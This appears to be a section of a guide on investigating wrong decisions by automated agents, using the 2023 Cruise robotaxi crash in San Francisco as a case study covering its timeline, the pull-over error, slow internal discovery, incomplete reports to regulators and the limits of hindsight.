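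The last step is to find out why each check did not stop the bad decision. The check may never have run, or it may have run on bad data, had no rule for the case, or flagged a problem that someone overruled. Each cause needs a different fix.

### The Cruise collision

None of the factory and plant incidents covered so far led to an official investigation of an AI decision, so this case comes from a public road. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the street.

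Two company documents describe what happened. One is Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which it had to submit to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The other is a report that Cruise (2024) commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by Exponent. The times below come from Exponent's analysis.

| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps into the crosswalk against the signal |
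| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hits her at about 35 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane; this is the last moment when braking could have avoided contact |
| −0.25 | The car begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at about 30 km/h, and its software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over with the pedestrian beneath it |
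| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 6 metres |

The investigators found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. They also reviewed 19 maintenance orders, including one for a camera that had needed recalibrating that morning.

The software inferred where the impact had occurred from the objects it had tracked just before. The pedestrian was low and close to the bumper, where the laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, so the software placed her at the car's side. It therefore began to pull the car over instead of making the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered. The car was already in the outermost lane and would have had no reason to move if its map had labelled the edge of that lane correctly.

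Pulling over was clearly a wrong decision on the available evidence. The car had braked for an object that it assumed might be a person, and it could have stayed where it was. But the first wrong decision may have come earlier, when the car didn't brake as the Nissan hit the pedestrian. The car had tracked both of them, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision.

The commissioned analysis says the Cruise car may not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to that first collision. This is hard to reconcile with the analysis's own braking figure, which puts the deadline for braking about two seconds after the Nissan hit her. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), a safety engineer's reading of the commissioned report, also concludes that the car had enough time to stop. The recall changed only the collision detection software. An investigation that started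 with the pull-over could easily have left the earlier decision unexamined.

Cruise spent about three weeks on the replay, reviewing past driving and running simulations. It concluded that the updated software would have kept the car still.

The check by a person failed because the car started moving again 0.05 seconds after stopping, without waiting for the remote operators, who connected within five seconds of the impact. The check on wheel rotation worked, though late. It stopped the car because one wheel's rotation no longer matched the others', which showed that the car wasn't moving as commanded. Without that stop, the car might have gone on for up to 30 metres.

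### How long discovery took

Cruise took more than six hours to tell its staff that one of its cars had dragged someone. The collision happened at 9:29 p.m., and according to the report Cruise commissioned, an engineer posted the first company-wide message about the dragging at 3:45 a.m. Yet in later interviews, one remote operator described hearing the bumps, and another described seeing the car already pulling over. A contractor at the scene had found blood two to three car lengths from where the car stopped.

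The full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system notified staff only at 6:28, once it had processed all the other data. Until then, the longest video they had was a 14-second clip that left out the dragging. The remote team had described the event as a minor collision, and the company didn't raise it to the highest severity until two hours after the impact.

Koopman found no scripted hand-off from the remote team to the incident team, and no mention of a method for preserving evidence beyond downloading the car's data. One employee said the staff had abandoned their response plan as "too manually intensive". A plant could have the same problem if the night shift knows what happened but the engineers have only a severity label.

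Containment was slow too. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company paused its whole driverless fleet two days later. Until then, other cars had been driving with the same collision software, which was in 950 vehicles according to the recall.

Cruise's chief executive resigned and the company dismissed nine executives, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise also laid off 24% of its employees. It later agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* reports that the company also accepted a $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year agreement that lets prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise breaks its terms.

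### Gaps in incident reporting

The penalties were for how Cruise reported the crash. US rules required a written account of what happened before, during and after it. NHTSA received the video on 3 October. Cruise filed its first written report later that day but left out the dragging, and did so again in a second report eight days later. NHTSA discovered the omission by watching the video.

Koopman traces the first report to a paralegal who worked with little oversight, and notes that two senior employees had approved a draft narrative that omitted the dragging. A plant can reduce this risk by attaching the decision record and raw readings to every written account and having someone other than the writer compare them.

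A report of a single event is also little help in judging how often such events happen. NHTSA now requires Cruise to report its mileage, the number of vehicles in operation and any software updates likely to affect their driving. The equivalent for an agent would be the number of decisions each version made, listed with that version's incidents.

Rules that require reports only after harm miss many wrong decisions. In an investigation of Cruise cars around pedestrians, NHTSA had two mandatory crash reports and found two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. Encroachments like these are warnings, but a system that collects only crashes may never record them. The severe injury reports that US employers file have a similar gap, because they leave out a wrong set point that ruins a batch but injures nobody. An agent could therefore make the same mistake in ten plants without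 any plant learning that it had happened elsewhere.

### The limits of hindsight

Once people know how an event ended, they can easily find warnings that seem obvious. Some of Cruise's staff made the opposite mistake, calling it "unrealistic" to expect the car to track the pedestrian through such a collision. Koopman argues that developers' opinions about what is reasonable shouldn't replace methodical safety engineering.

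He also objects that the technical analysis keeps changing its standard. It accepts the car's confident prediction that the pedestrian would leave its lane, then excuses the car for failing to predict the Nissan's collision, and elsewhere asks whether a human driver could have reacted in time. An investigator can avoid this by choosing the standard first. For an agent in a plant, that standard could be what a trained operator with the same readings would have done, or what the hazard analysis required.

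The choice of investigator also matters. Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and the public version of its analysis is heavily redacted. Koopman, whose own conclusions rest on these two reports, advises readers to assume that both show Cruise in the best possible light.

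A single crash can't establish how common the problem is. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles, and its cars had driven just over 5 million when this one happened. The chance of at least one such collision by then was about 39% at the higher rate and about 5% at the lower rate. The crash therefore fits the higher rate better but doesn't rule out the lower one. Cruise didn't explain in the recall report how it arrived at the range.

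Hindsight can also lead engineers to adopt a harmful fix, as in the earlier case of the seized spare pump. After the worn pump in the first example, a plant might forbid the agent to start any spare whose maintenance record is more than a week old. Engineers should first test that rule on past decisions, including those that ended well. If it would have blocked one bad start and 40 good ones, it would have caused more plant stops than it prevented. Checking the flow a minute after each start would have revealed the worn pump while still allowing the 40 good starts.
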